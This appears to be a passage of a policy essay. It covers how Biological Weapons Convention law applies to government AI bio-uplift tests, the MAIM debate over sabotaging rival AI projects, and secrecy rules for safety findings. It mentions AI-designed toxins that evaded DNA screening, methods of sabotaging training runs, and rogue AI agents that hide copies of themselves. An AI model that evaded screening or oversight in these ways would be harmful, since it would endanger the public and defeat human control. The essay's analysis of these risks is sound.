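The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It had 184 members by December 2022, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention*, an Austrian newspaper report. Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep:

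1. germs or toxins whose kind or amount can't be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes"
2. weapons and delivery devices "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

Under the first paragraph of Article I, whether a biological agent is legal depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but a vat of the same bacterium with no medical or protective use would break the treaty. Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment* explains that the drafters chose this wording so that new technology would not make the ban obsolete. The drawback is that people often can't tell from the bacterium alone whether it is legal.

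The second paragraph contains no exception for peaceful purposes. Enemark argues in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that "designed" refers to the object, not its owner's plans. A rifle is still designed to fire bullets even if someone uses it to stir paint.

Article I does not mention research, including threat characterization, which is defensive work that studies, and sometimes reproduces, what an attacker could make. A White House memorandum of 1969 had already allowed American scientists to study offensive aspects of germs where necessary to develop defenses, and the United States interprets the treaty in the same way. A second memorandum, in 1975, permitted "vulnerability studies" but did not expressly permit the creation of new pathogens. In 1989 the commander of the Army's infectious disease institute told the Senate that the convention prohibited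 research to make microbes more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. American officials have therefore disagreed about where defense ends.

No international body decides who is right. The convention has no implementing organization, though a member can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction. The convention had only a handful of administrators in 2018, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had 500 staff, according to UN News' *Terrorists potentially target millions in makeshift biological weapons ‘laboratories’, UN forum hears* (2018). Members don't have to allow outside checks. Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations and inspections, but the Bush administration rejected it in August 2001, partly because inspectors might have exposed classified threat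 research.

### Three secret projects

Weeks later The New York Times revealed three such projects. In Clear Vision, a CIA contractor rebuilt a small Soviet germ bomb and tested it with harmless bacteria. In Bacchus, a Defense Department agency built a small production plant from commercially available equipment to learn whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. The agency used the plant to make harmless stand-ins for anthrax. Jefferson was a plan to reproduce an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had modified and test whether the American vaccine still worked against it.

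The Bush administration argued that all three were legal because their purpose was defensive. That view is consistent with American criminal law, which exempts delivery systems as well as germs when their purpose is peaceful. But the convention exempts only germs, and several legal scholars concluded that the Soviet bomb violated it. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, told critics its drafters had never meant to allow delivery devices for defense. If they had, any country could have built the parts of a complete weapon and called them defensive.

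The United States gave its interpretation of "designed" when it objected to another member's reservation. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the United States held that the ban covers items whose design shows that they could have no other use, or that someone intended them to be capable of the banned use. The ICRC comments that few devices would meet these criteria. A copy of a Soviet germ bomb seems to meet them.

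Some people inside the government also objected to Clear Vision. According to slides by the biological weapons scholar Leitenberg (2009), advisers warned the CIA's director in 1999 that others would see the project as a violation, and that the United States would call it one if another country did the same. The National Security Council approved it anyway, over the State Department's dissent.

Enemark considers Jefferson the easiest of the three to defend, because it involved a gram or less of a strain that somebody else had already created. He finds Bacchus questionable because the plant could have made real anthrax, even though its actual product was harmless.

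Both sides of this dispute accept that states may develop vaccines, detectors and protective equipment, and that whether a state may hold a given germ depends on its purpose. They disagree about whether a defensive purpose can justify a delivery device, and about how far a state may go in creating a threat to study it.

### How uplift tests work

An uplift test measures how much a model improves people's ability to carry out a harmful task, compared with other resources. "Uplift" can also refer to beneficial gains, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out.

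The organizers usually assign volunteers at random to two groups, one with the model and one with only the internet. Graders who don't know which group a person belonged to then score the results.

The tasks range from written questions to laboratory work, and the results differ sharply between them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based questions and problems from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly 3.5. The models made no clear difference on one set of long written answers.

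An AI model's good answers to written questions don't prove that someone using it can do the laboratory work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. A researcher who co-authored the largest laboratory trial so far wrote in the same publication that nobody knew whether this would help a novice in the laboratory.

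*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use the internet without AI, and the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The participants received goals and safety training but no instructions. Their tasks modeled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

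Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that chance matters a great deal with so few successes. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

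The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI greatly reducing people's chances of success or more than doubling them. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. An analysis that pooled all the tasks afterward estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, again with a wide range. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

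The trial therefore makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. A real attacker would also have to find materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps into one project, none of which the trial included.

Some of the failures came from bad advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the AI group's notebooks and chat records for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, a choice they could make entirely on a computer. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by counting all 56. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. Newer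 models may well help novices more, but measuring how much would require another trial.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test in which novices wrote plans with either Reflection's model or a competitor's, Kimi K3. The differences were not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. In November 2026 Reflection was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

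The results of such trials could change how worried governments should be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat trial showed a fivefold improvement. Uplift tests therefore have a plausible protective purpose, which is the relevant question under Article I.

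### Four tests of rising concern

Enemark and Tucker made their arguments roughly two decades before governments tested AI models for biological danger, so applying those arguments to these tests is an inference.

In a written-question test, a government official asks a model questions with its safeguards off, and specialists grade the answers. Nobody makes an agent or a device, so Article I does not seem to prohibit the test. Enemark reaches the same conclusion about Los Alamos's computer simulations of smallpox attacks, although a scientist on that project said that the results could become "a terrorist recipe" in the wrong hands. The answers might still serve as evidence in a dispute. If a state was already developing a weapon, records of its scientists asking a model for help could be used to help show their purpose.

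Hong and colleagues ran a private trial, but governments do similar work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos tested whether AI helped its own employees, none of whom had laboratory experience, with a harmless bacterial task that stood in for dangerous work. A small quantity of a harmless organism easily passes the convention's purpose test.

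Enemark thinks the equipment used in Bacchus might have broken the second paragraph even though the bacteria were harmless, so using a stand-in doesn't settle every legal question. His objection has little force against an ordinary teaching or research laboratory, which nobody designed for hostile use. It would be much stronger against a government that asked novices to build a device for spreading germs, even if they filled it with water. Lawyers who defended Clear Vision would presumably accept such a test, while those who agree with Leonard would not.

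Companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. A tester can have a model design new sequences and see whether the software catches them. Microsoft researchers found that altered toxin designs could get past much of this screening, and suppliers then received patches, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary summary. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents are also making biological design tools easier for novices to use.

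If nobody orders the DNA, the test produces only a computer file. Lawyers could disagree about whether creating that file is research, which Article I doesn't mention, or the first stage of "developing" a toxin, which Article I bans. Those who take the second view could argue that a toxin designed to escape detection has no peaceful use. The tester could answer that the design does have a peaceful use, because people need to know what a filter misses before they can fix it.

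A tester's claim to a protective purpose is convincing if the screening companies receive the results and fix their software. An agency that kept the designs that evaded screening secret would have a harder time making that claim, and would be in much the same position as one that keeps a zero-day secret. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process might cover a conventional flaw in the screening software, but the sequences themselves don't fit its definition of a software vulnerability well.

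Scientists have already physically produced viruses designed by AI models for medical purposes. A team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute had AI models design viruses that infect only bacteria, synthesized nearly 300 of the designs and obtained 16 working viruses (Ozkan, 2026, *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time*). The work may lead to treatments for bacterial infections, so its peaceful purpose is clear.

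A government that did the same with a human pathogen, to learn whether a model's dangerous suggestion would work, would face the hardest legal case. It couldn't argue that the threat already existed, which is the best defense of Jefferson. In 2004 Colonel Gerald Parker, a Department of Homeland Security official, said that his department would not make pathogens more harmful for "'what-if' type studies", but might have to examine such a change if validated information indicated that somebody had already made it. A model's suggestion is not evidence that anyone has followed it, so this kind of test would not meet Parker's condition.

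Defenders of the test could argue that a suggestion available to millions of users is a real threat, and that waiting for an attacker to try it would be reckless. This argument is stronger than it was in 2004, when Tucker could reply that terrorists had only rudimentary skills. His other objection, which has held up better, is that there are many possible pathogens, and a defender who prepares for one can't be confident that an attacker will choose it. The government would also have created a new danger, because the pathogen could escape or someone could steal it.

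### What a government learns

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows whether it needs them. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because, after testing, it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. A government can also use similar results to decide which suppliers, materials or services to protect.

The records of a test reveal more than its score. Defenders can use a list of the errors that stopped novices to learn which barriers still work, but attackers can use it to learn what to correct. Grading can also require sensitive material. Reflection's graders checked the plans for 14 elements needed to succeed in a laboratory, and such a list is close to a set of instructions.

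The difference premise is weak for most of these trials, because a state with its own weapons scientists would learn little from watching novices. Tests on trained people may be more useful to such a state. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. This possibility also gives defenders a good reason to run those tests.

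Theft by an insider may be a greater danger than use by the government that ran the test. Tucker thought trusted scientists were more likely to leak dangerous material than outsiders were to break in, and noted that the skill behind the 2001 anthrax letters suggested someone with experience in biodefense. Copying a chat record is easier than carrying a vial of pathogen out of the building, and the laboratory may not notice the theft because it still has the original.

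### How a classified test looks to a rival

Foreign governments can't observe intent directly. A paper hosted by the Federation of American Scientists sometimes manages to separate offensive from defensive research, but mainly by relying on prior beliefs about the country's whole program, and it acknowledges that this reasoning is circular.

American officials have judged China in a similar way. In 2005 the State Department reported that China had kept part of an offensive program, and warned that published Chinese research on how bacteria survive in the air could apply to weapons. A year earlier, the deputy director of a new American biodefense center had summarized its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark points out that the same words would describe a weapons program.

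Tucker describes this as a security dilemma. One state studies a threat to protect itself, its rivals see a new capability, and they begin similar work in case the first state is lying. He warns that defensive programs could gradually become offensive. His prediction about how states react is difficult to test because they hide their biological programs.

AI testing could easily produce the same suspicion. A rival knows that American nuclear weapons laboratories belong to the TRAINS task force, and that CAISI's newer agreements allow classified tests. It can read how Hong and colleagues ran their trial and which stand-in they used, but it can't tell whether the staff in a classified test only asked a model questions or also made what its answers described. A cautious intelligence service may assume they made it.

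In December 2022 Russia repeated its claim that the United States and Ukraine ran secret bioweapon laboratories, Tiroler Tageszeitung reported. It had produced no evidence for similar complaints at the Security Council, and there has been no sign of such laboratories. Russia would probably make accusations about AI tests however much the United States published about them. But many other governments have no fixed opinion, and a credible description of the work would make it easier for them to dismiss a false accusation.

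### Declarations, outside review and stand-ins

Members of the convention can already describe their biodefense work in annual declarations known as confidence-building measures. The United States had presented its declarations as a model for other countries, but left out all three projects that the Times revealed. The Bush administration seemed to imply that the declarations covered only the Defense Department's work. Under that interpretation, an AI test by the Energy Department or CAISI would not appear either.

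Tucker proposed that the United States list every biodefense project, including classified ones, omit only the technical details that could help an attacker, and explain why any secret experiment had to be secret. A declaration of an AI test could identify the agency, the general purpose, any stand-ins and whether anyone had produced a physical agent, without revealing the model's answers. The declaration would reassure cautious governments more than suspicious ones, because nobody can verify it.

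Outside reviewers could restore some of the missing trust. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which considered the risks of publishing and authorized publication. The board was not fully independent, because two funders each had a representative on it. One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, which the AI industry runs. Government tests would need reviewers with security clearances and the power to stop an experiment before it begins. Clear Vision was reviewed by officials of the same government, who overruled the department that objected. Tucker also wanted allied countries to carry out threat studies together, so that scientists from several governments would know what had happened.

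The simplest remedy is to allow only harmless stand-ins. A government could adopt that rule now without amending the treaty, and it would rule out the most dangerous of the four tests. Testers could still measure whether a model improves people's skills, but they couldn't confirm that a particular dangerous design works. That seems an acceptable loss, since developers can block a model from giving such designs without proving that each one would succeed. The government would also have to ban building delivery devices, because under Leonard's interpretation a device filled with harmless bacteria can still count as a germ bomb.

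A binding international system looks much further away. In 2022 Russia proposed new talks on a legally binding protocol and mandatory declarations of biological work abroad, according to NEWS.ru's *Стали известны меры России по укреплению конвенции о запрете биооружия*. The declarations would heavily affect American projects in other countries. That December members agreed to set up a working group on confidence-building and verification. Three years later its chair, Frederico Meyer, called the "international situation" the biggest gap in bioweapons governance, according to Asianet Newsable's *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'*.

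President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would pioneer an AI-based system for verifying the convention, according to *The Invisible Inspectors* in Malone News, a partisan newsletter that supports the idea. The newsletter describes software that would search DNA orders, equipment purchases, scientific papers and environmental samples for suspicious patterns. Such software might detect a government producing what a model had proposed, but it would almost certainly miss a classified test in which officials only asked the model questions.

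## The argument that sabotaging rival AI projects makes AI safer

The Biological Weapons Convention is based on the assumption that the world is safer if no state can attack with germs. Some people who worry about AI, by contrast, think a government able to disable a rival's AI project could prevent a catastrophe. If they are right, the harm premise fails in at least some cases, because a finding that helped an offensive unit could make AI safer.

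The best-known version of this argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect any state that seeks sole control of it to face sabotage from its rivals, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They deny that they are calling for attacks, and argue that states will threaten sabotage anyway and that some planning could make those threats less likely to end in war.

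### How the deterrent is supposed to work

The argument has four steps. A state with sole control of superintelligence could design weapons faster than anyone else, or it could lose control of the system, and its rivals would be in danger either way. Those rivals can find out about the project by spying on it. They can also disable it, because training the most capable models takes enormous data centers that are hard to hide or protect. A government that expects this will hold back or slow down, which gives researchers time to work on safety.

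The sabotage would begin with the mildest methods and become more severe if the project continued:

1. covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run
2. open cyberattacks
3. physical attacks on data centers and their power supply
4. wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

Starting with limited sabotage gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that is enough. Governments would prepare by telling each other which projects they could not tolerate, developing cyberattacks in advance, and building data centers far from cities so that strikes on them would kill fewer people.

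The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it after a first strike. Under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival has finished the project, and no retaliation is involved. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

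Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, including an unmistakable attack, a known attacker and a counterstrike that is almost certain to succeed. They find none of the seven clearly present with AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard because their deterrent doesn't need retaliation and works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. That is a fair reply, but without those features the nuclear comparison is much less reassuring. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that the Cold War didn't become a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first.

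### Would one state's lead endanger the others?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate other states. When they wrote in 2025, AI was improving at a manageable pace and China was only about six months behind the United States. A rival could also steal the finished model's weights, and a nuclear power could probably protect enough of its missiles to retaliate. Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. New discoveries would then take years to test and manufacture.

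Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow suddenly once AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, a process they call an intelligence recursion. If that made research ten times faster, a six-month head start would equal five years of progress at the old pace. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's essay adds that stealing weights is a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between rivals. But theft also gives a second government a dangerous model, so it does little for anyone who mainly fears losing control of the AI.

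Governments also have to believe in the danger before they act on it. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. One reader told him this was too high, because China's leaders will always find someone in their own industry to assure them that they are only slightly behind.

### Seeing the project in time

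A government can count a rival's data centers and chips far more easily than it can learn about a new algorithm. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it needed much less computing infrastructure than American models.

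The essay describes two possible errors. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and recommend an attack, or they might miss a real bid. Because missing one could be disastrous, each side has a reason to act on weak evidence, and each knows that the other does too. Close surveillance could make this worse, since a spy who can see how far a project has come can often steal its methods.

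Even with perfect surveillance, a state would still have to decide when to attack. Hendrycks has suggested acting when a rival has thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that developers automate their research gradually, so there may be no single day on which they cross that line. A model trained to write better software also becomes better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended it. If automated research improved AI quickly, a state that waited for it to begin would have almost no time to respond.

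Under the proposal, states would address poor visibility by using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a deterrent doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if talks fail, states will learn where the limit is from the early, milder attacks.

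That last argument conflicts with the secrecy of the mildest methods. Engineers who blame a ruined training run on faulty hardware will not learn that their government has crossed a foreign state's red line. An obvious attack sends a clearer message but makes retaliation more likely.

### Stopping a project or only slowing it

Developers watch training runs closely and save copies of the model along the way, so if someone corrupts a run, they can return to an earlier copy and lose only the work done since. MIRI expects attacks on hardware to have limited effects too, because AI chips differ in design and belong to many organizations, and operators can cut the power when they notice something wrong. Stuxnet seems to have disabled only about a tenth of the centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. In two war games about superintelligence that MIRI discusses, players often had the United States and China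 sabotage each other's projects, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. War games are weak evidence about real attacks, but the result fits what happened in Iran.

Missiles would do more damage, but Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Destroying a data center also wouldn't destroy copies of the model weights stored elsewhere.

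The number of possible targets could grow as training becomes more efficient. A reader of Delaney's review noted that if the computing cost of a given result falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that costs $1 billion will cost about $4 million five years later. Governments could hide a project of that size fairly easily.

Hendrycks and Khoja stress how exposed AI development was when they wrote, with lax security at most companies and a fragile chip supply chain. Fixing these weaknesses would take a lot of time and effort that developers need to stay competitive. Delaney adds that an attacker might only need to claim to have planted a trojan, because a government that could not disprove the claim might not trust its own model with military work.

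Both sides could be right, since sabotage might work well at first and then lose its effect as developers improve their defenses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that once frontier projects can resist cyberattack and other sabotage, the deterrent would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

### Would the threat change anyone's decision?

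Suppose Washington has to decide whether to stop a project that Beijing threatens to sabotage. If it stops, it loses the project. If it continues and Beijing attacks successfully, it also loses the project, but if Beijing is bluffing or the attack fails, Washington gets superintelligence. Continuing looks at least as good as stopping in every case. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues raised this objection soon after the proposal appeared, and it is hard to answer as long as Beijing threatens only the project itself.

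Sabotage could deter a rival if it threatened something more valuable than the AI project. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that an attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the opponent suffer even if the attempt succeeds. Sabotage that only delays a project is weak denial. To deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake, the threat would probably have to include punishment, such as attacks on power grids or armed forces, which would greatly increase the risk of war.

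Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a government determined to race. It can push that government away from the riskiest methods, especially fully automated research, and force it to spend money on protection. If the government refuses to talk and hardens its data centers, its rivals at least learn what it intends. But a government that only fears foreign hackers would harden its data centers too, so hardening is ambiguous evidence of intent.

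Companies complicate the decision further, because they build most frontier AI and have their own reasons to hurry. MIRI suggests that a government might let them continue for fear that any interference would make the country lose its lead. Delaney expects the US government to take more control once China begins attacking. That seems plausible, but the deterrent would already have failed by then.

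The threat of retaliation could deter the saboteur as well. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which allowed a nuclear response to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of warning as evidence that vague threats work. If they are right, such a warning should also make Beijing hesitate to sabotage an American data center.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a forum post, claims that the standoff has no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. That can't be true of a game with a finite number of players and choices, which always has an equilibrium if players may choose at random. The post argues more plausibly that mutual restraint might not be an equilibrium, so uncertainty would lead to miscalculation.

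Hendrycks and Khoja think that many of these complaints are about the race itself, since fear and bad intelligence could start a war even if nobody had written a theory of deterrence. They propose talks and inspections to reduce that danger. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, also treats the race as a possible source of instability. But critics such as Mazarr and his colleagues, who feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", can accept this and still think that a policy of preparing attacks adds to the danger.

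Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would fear being disempowered, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance of the whole sequence. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, and he treats them as largely independent.

Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the damage that a rival's AI could do. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, while each disperses and protects its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. This approach conflicts directly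 with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable. Another weakness is that resilience to foreign attack doesn't stop a domestic developer from losing control of its model.

### When the added risk outweighs the benefit

Let *r* be the chance that a rival's project causes a catastrophe. Sabotage removes a share *s* of that risk but adds a new risk *x*, because the rival may retaliate or because one side may then rush its work. The total risk after sabotage is approximately

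*r*(1 − *s*) + *x*

This is lower than *r* only if

*r* · *s* > *x*

For example, if *r* is 10% and *s* is 30%, sabotage removes three percentage points of risk, so it helps only if *x* is below three. The total falls from 10% to 8% if *x* is one point, but rises to 12% if *x* is five points.

Bad intelligence makes the limit stricter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the target is the dangerous project the attacker has in mind and a 50% chance that it is harmless. That halves the expected benefit, but the attack can still start a war, so *x* must now stay below 1.5 points.

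The value of *s* depends on both whether the sabotage causes a long delay and whether people use the delay to make AI safer. A 60% chance of a long delay that would halve the risk gives an *s* of 30%. If the developer instead spends the delay rebuilding in secret and then skips its safety tests to catch up, *s* could be zero.

Nobody can measure any of these three quantities. No superintelligence project has been completed, so *r* can't be estimated from past projects. Engineers could measure how many days of training a developer lost to an attack, but *s* also depends on what the developer would have done with those days. No nuclear power is known to have openly attacked another's AI industry, so there are no past cases from which to estimate *x* either. People who disagree about sabotage may simply be starting from different guesses about these quantities.

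Supporters could rightly object that a successful threat never has to be carried out, which would reduce *x*. But a standing threat also creates a risk, because a false alarm could set off an attack at any time.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention the much stricter standard of Arthur Compton, a physicist on the first atomic bomb project, who would not accept a chance of more than three in a million of destroying the world. If a rival's project met this standard, an *s* of 30% would require *x* to be below about one in a million, and no cyberattack on a nuclear power could plausibly be that safe. Sabotage therefore makes sense only against a project whose risk is thousands of times what Compton would have accepted.

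The inequality also leaves out who holds power afterward. Delaney compares an American victory in the race with a successful slowdown, which leaves the United States and China sharing the future. The slowdown gives researchers a better chance of making AI safe, but someone who puts a very low value on a future shared with China might still prefer the race. Another person might reject both because the slowdown could involve a nuclear war.

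### Enforcing an agreement

Sabotage could also help enforce limits that states have agreed on. In 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to frontier AI development and wrote that participating countries should be willing to bomb a data center that broke the ban. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary governments won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations.

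An agreement between rival governments avoids some of the problems with unilateral sabotage. It can define a violation in advance, and inspectors can check for one, so a government doesn't have to guess its rival's intentions from stolen documents. MIRI recommends limits on activities that are easier to observe than automated research, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. Those limits would take effect much earlier, but they would also delay some of AI's benefits.

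But an agreement also creates alternatives to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss off-switches that states would control jointly, and a violator could lose access to chips or face sanctions. An undisclosed exploit is a worse enforcement tool because a government can't prove it has one without helping its rival find and fix the flaw, and a threat the rival can't verify may not deter it.

The enforcement argument therefore supports having some means of stopping a violator, possibly including force, but it doesn't justify giving offensive units what safety testers learn. It is even a reason to withhold those findings, because a government is much less likely to admit inspectors who also help prepare attacks.

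### Stopping an AI system out of control

In an emergency, the target might be software that no government controls. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their most pressing needs was to find out who or what was responsible. An American counterattack on servers in China could look like an act of war if Beijing did not know or did not believe that rogue agents were running on them.

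People who can break into computers would be useful in such a crisis. If the agents were running on stolen accounts in many countries and the owners could not remove them, an offensive team might be able to shut them down faster than anyone else. The inequality could also favor action, because the danger would be present and visible and other governments might give permission.

Some safety findings would also help against rogue agents. A tester might know an input that reliably makes the model stop working, or how its agents hide copies of themselves. This is the strongest argument for passing a finding to an offensive unit, but the developer could wait until the emergency began to hand it over, or put it in a response plan that says who may use it and when. Keeping ordinary software flaws unpatched for such an emergency would be a mistake, because the rogue agents could exploit the same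 flaws to spread.

### Having offensive units and supplying them

If the argument for deterrence is sound, it justifies a government having people who can disable an AI project. The United States already has such people. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that preparing attacks on rivals' technology is part of a cyber command's mandate even when little is at stake. Safety researchers would have to add something these units could not get for themselves, so the difference premise matters here too.

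Most safety findings would be of little use to a saboteur. A jailbreak for an American chatbot can't shut down a Chinese data center, and a biological uplift test has no use in sabotage. Counter-AI research would be more useful, especially methods for corrupting a model during training, as would flaws in the software that companies use to manage thousands of chips.

American developers probably run much of the same software. If an agency kept such a flaw to use against a rival's project, it would leave American projects open to sabotage and theft, and stolen weights could end up with people who take fewer precautions. That adds to *x*. A strict supporter of MAIM, who wants both sides to stay vulnerable, might be content to leave American projects exposed deliberately, but criminals could also use the flaw, and they aren't part of any standoff.

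CSET, a technology and security research center at Georgetown University, recommends that the United States commit to restraint in operations against AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant. A government can follow that advice and still keep the ability to act in an emergency, but not reliably if testers pass their findings to operators informally, because nobody would have weighed the risk of escalation before the attack was ready.

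There could be exceptions, such as a flaw found only in a rival's dangerous project. A researcher who discloses that flaw to an offensive unit is knowingly supplying an attack, and has to judge whether that attack would reduce the risk. The case for deterrence doesn't extend to a developer that lent its model to the government for safety testing and never made that judgment.

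## Secrecy and its cost to civilian defenders

An agency that saves a software flaw to use against a rival's AI project has to hide it from the American hospitals and AI companies that run the same software. Agencies keep other safety findings secret with no attack in mind, and sometimes they are right to. But when a finding is secret, civilian defenders can't act on it and outsiders can't tell who has used it.

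### How a finding becomes secret

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets the basic rules for classification. An authorized official can make the initial decision to classify information, called original classification, after concluding that its release could damage national security in a way the official can describe. The information must fall into one of several categories, such as weaknesses in systems important to national security. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it.

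Derivative classification happens without such a decision, because anyone who repeats, summarizes or builds on classified information has to give the new document the same protection. An evaluator who writes up a model's results on the NSA's classified benchmark may therefore produce a classified report even if nobody thinks those results are dangerous.

Neither rule applies to research that a company does alone and keeps in its own files. It is less clear whether they apply to joint tests, because a government employee may have produced the finding using the company's model.

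The law is much stricter for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "born secret", from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. In principle, the rule could cover a warhead design that a chatbot wrote. Courts have not settled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material.

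Congress has passed no law allowing an agency to classify private AI research. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that an agency would need one. They think classification would be sound policy, but they expect courts to treat it as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Academic research would get the strongest protection, and a company's research might get less.

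Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office orders a private inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency finds that publishing the patent application would harm national security. AI developers can avoid these orders by not applying for patents, and many of their methods are trade secrets anyway.

Export law can also restrict private research by requiring a license before someone shares controlled technology with foreigners. A developer will usually want government testers to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they see an unreleased model, and an agency may want the developer to sign one before it shares intelligence. Contracts probably keep researchers outside government silent more often than classification does.

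Officials can also decline to publish unclassified documents. Anyone may request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can refuse under the exemptions for trade secrets and internal deliberations, and a lawsuit over a refusal can take years.

### Academic cryptography, 1977 to 1981

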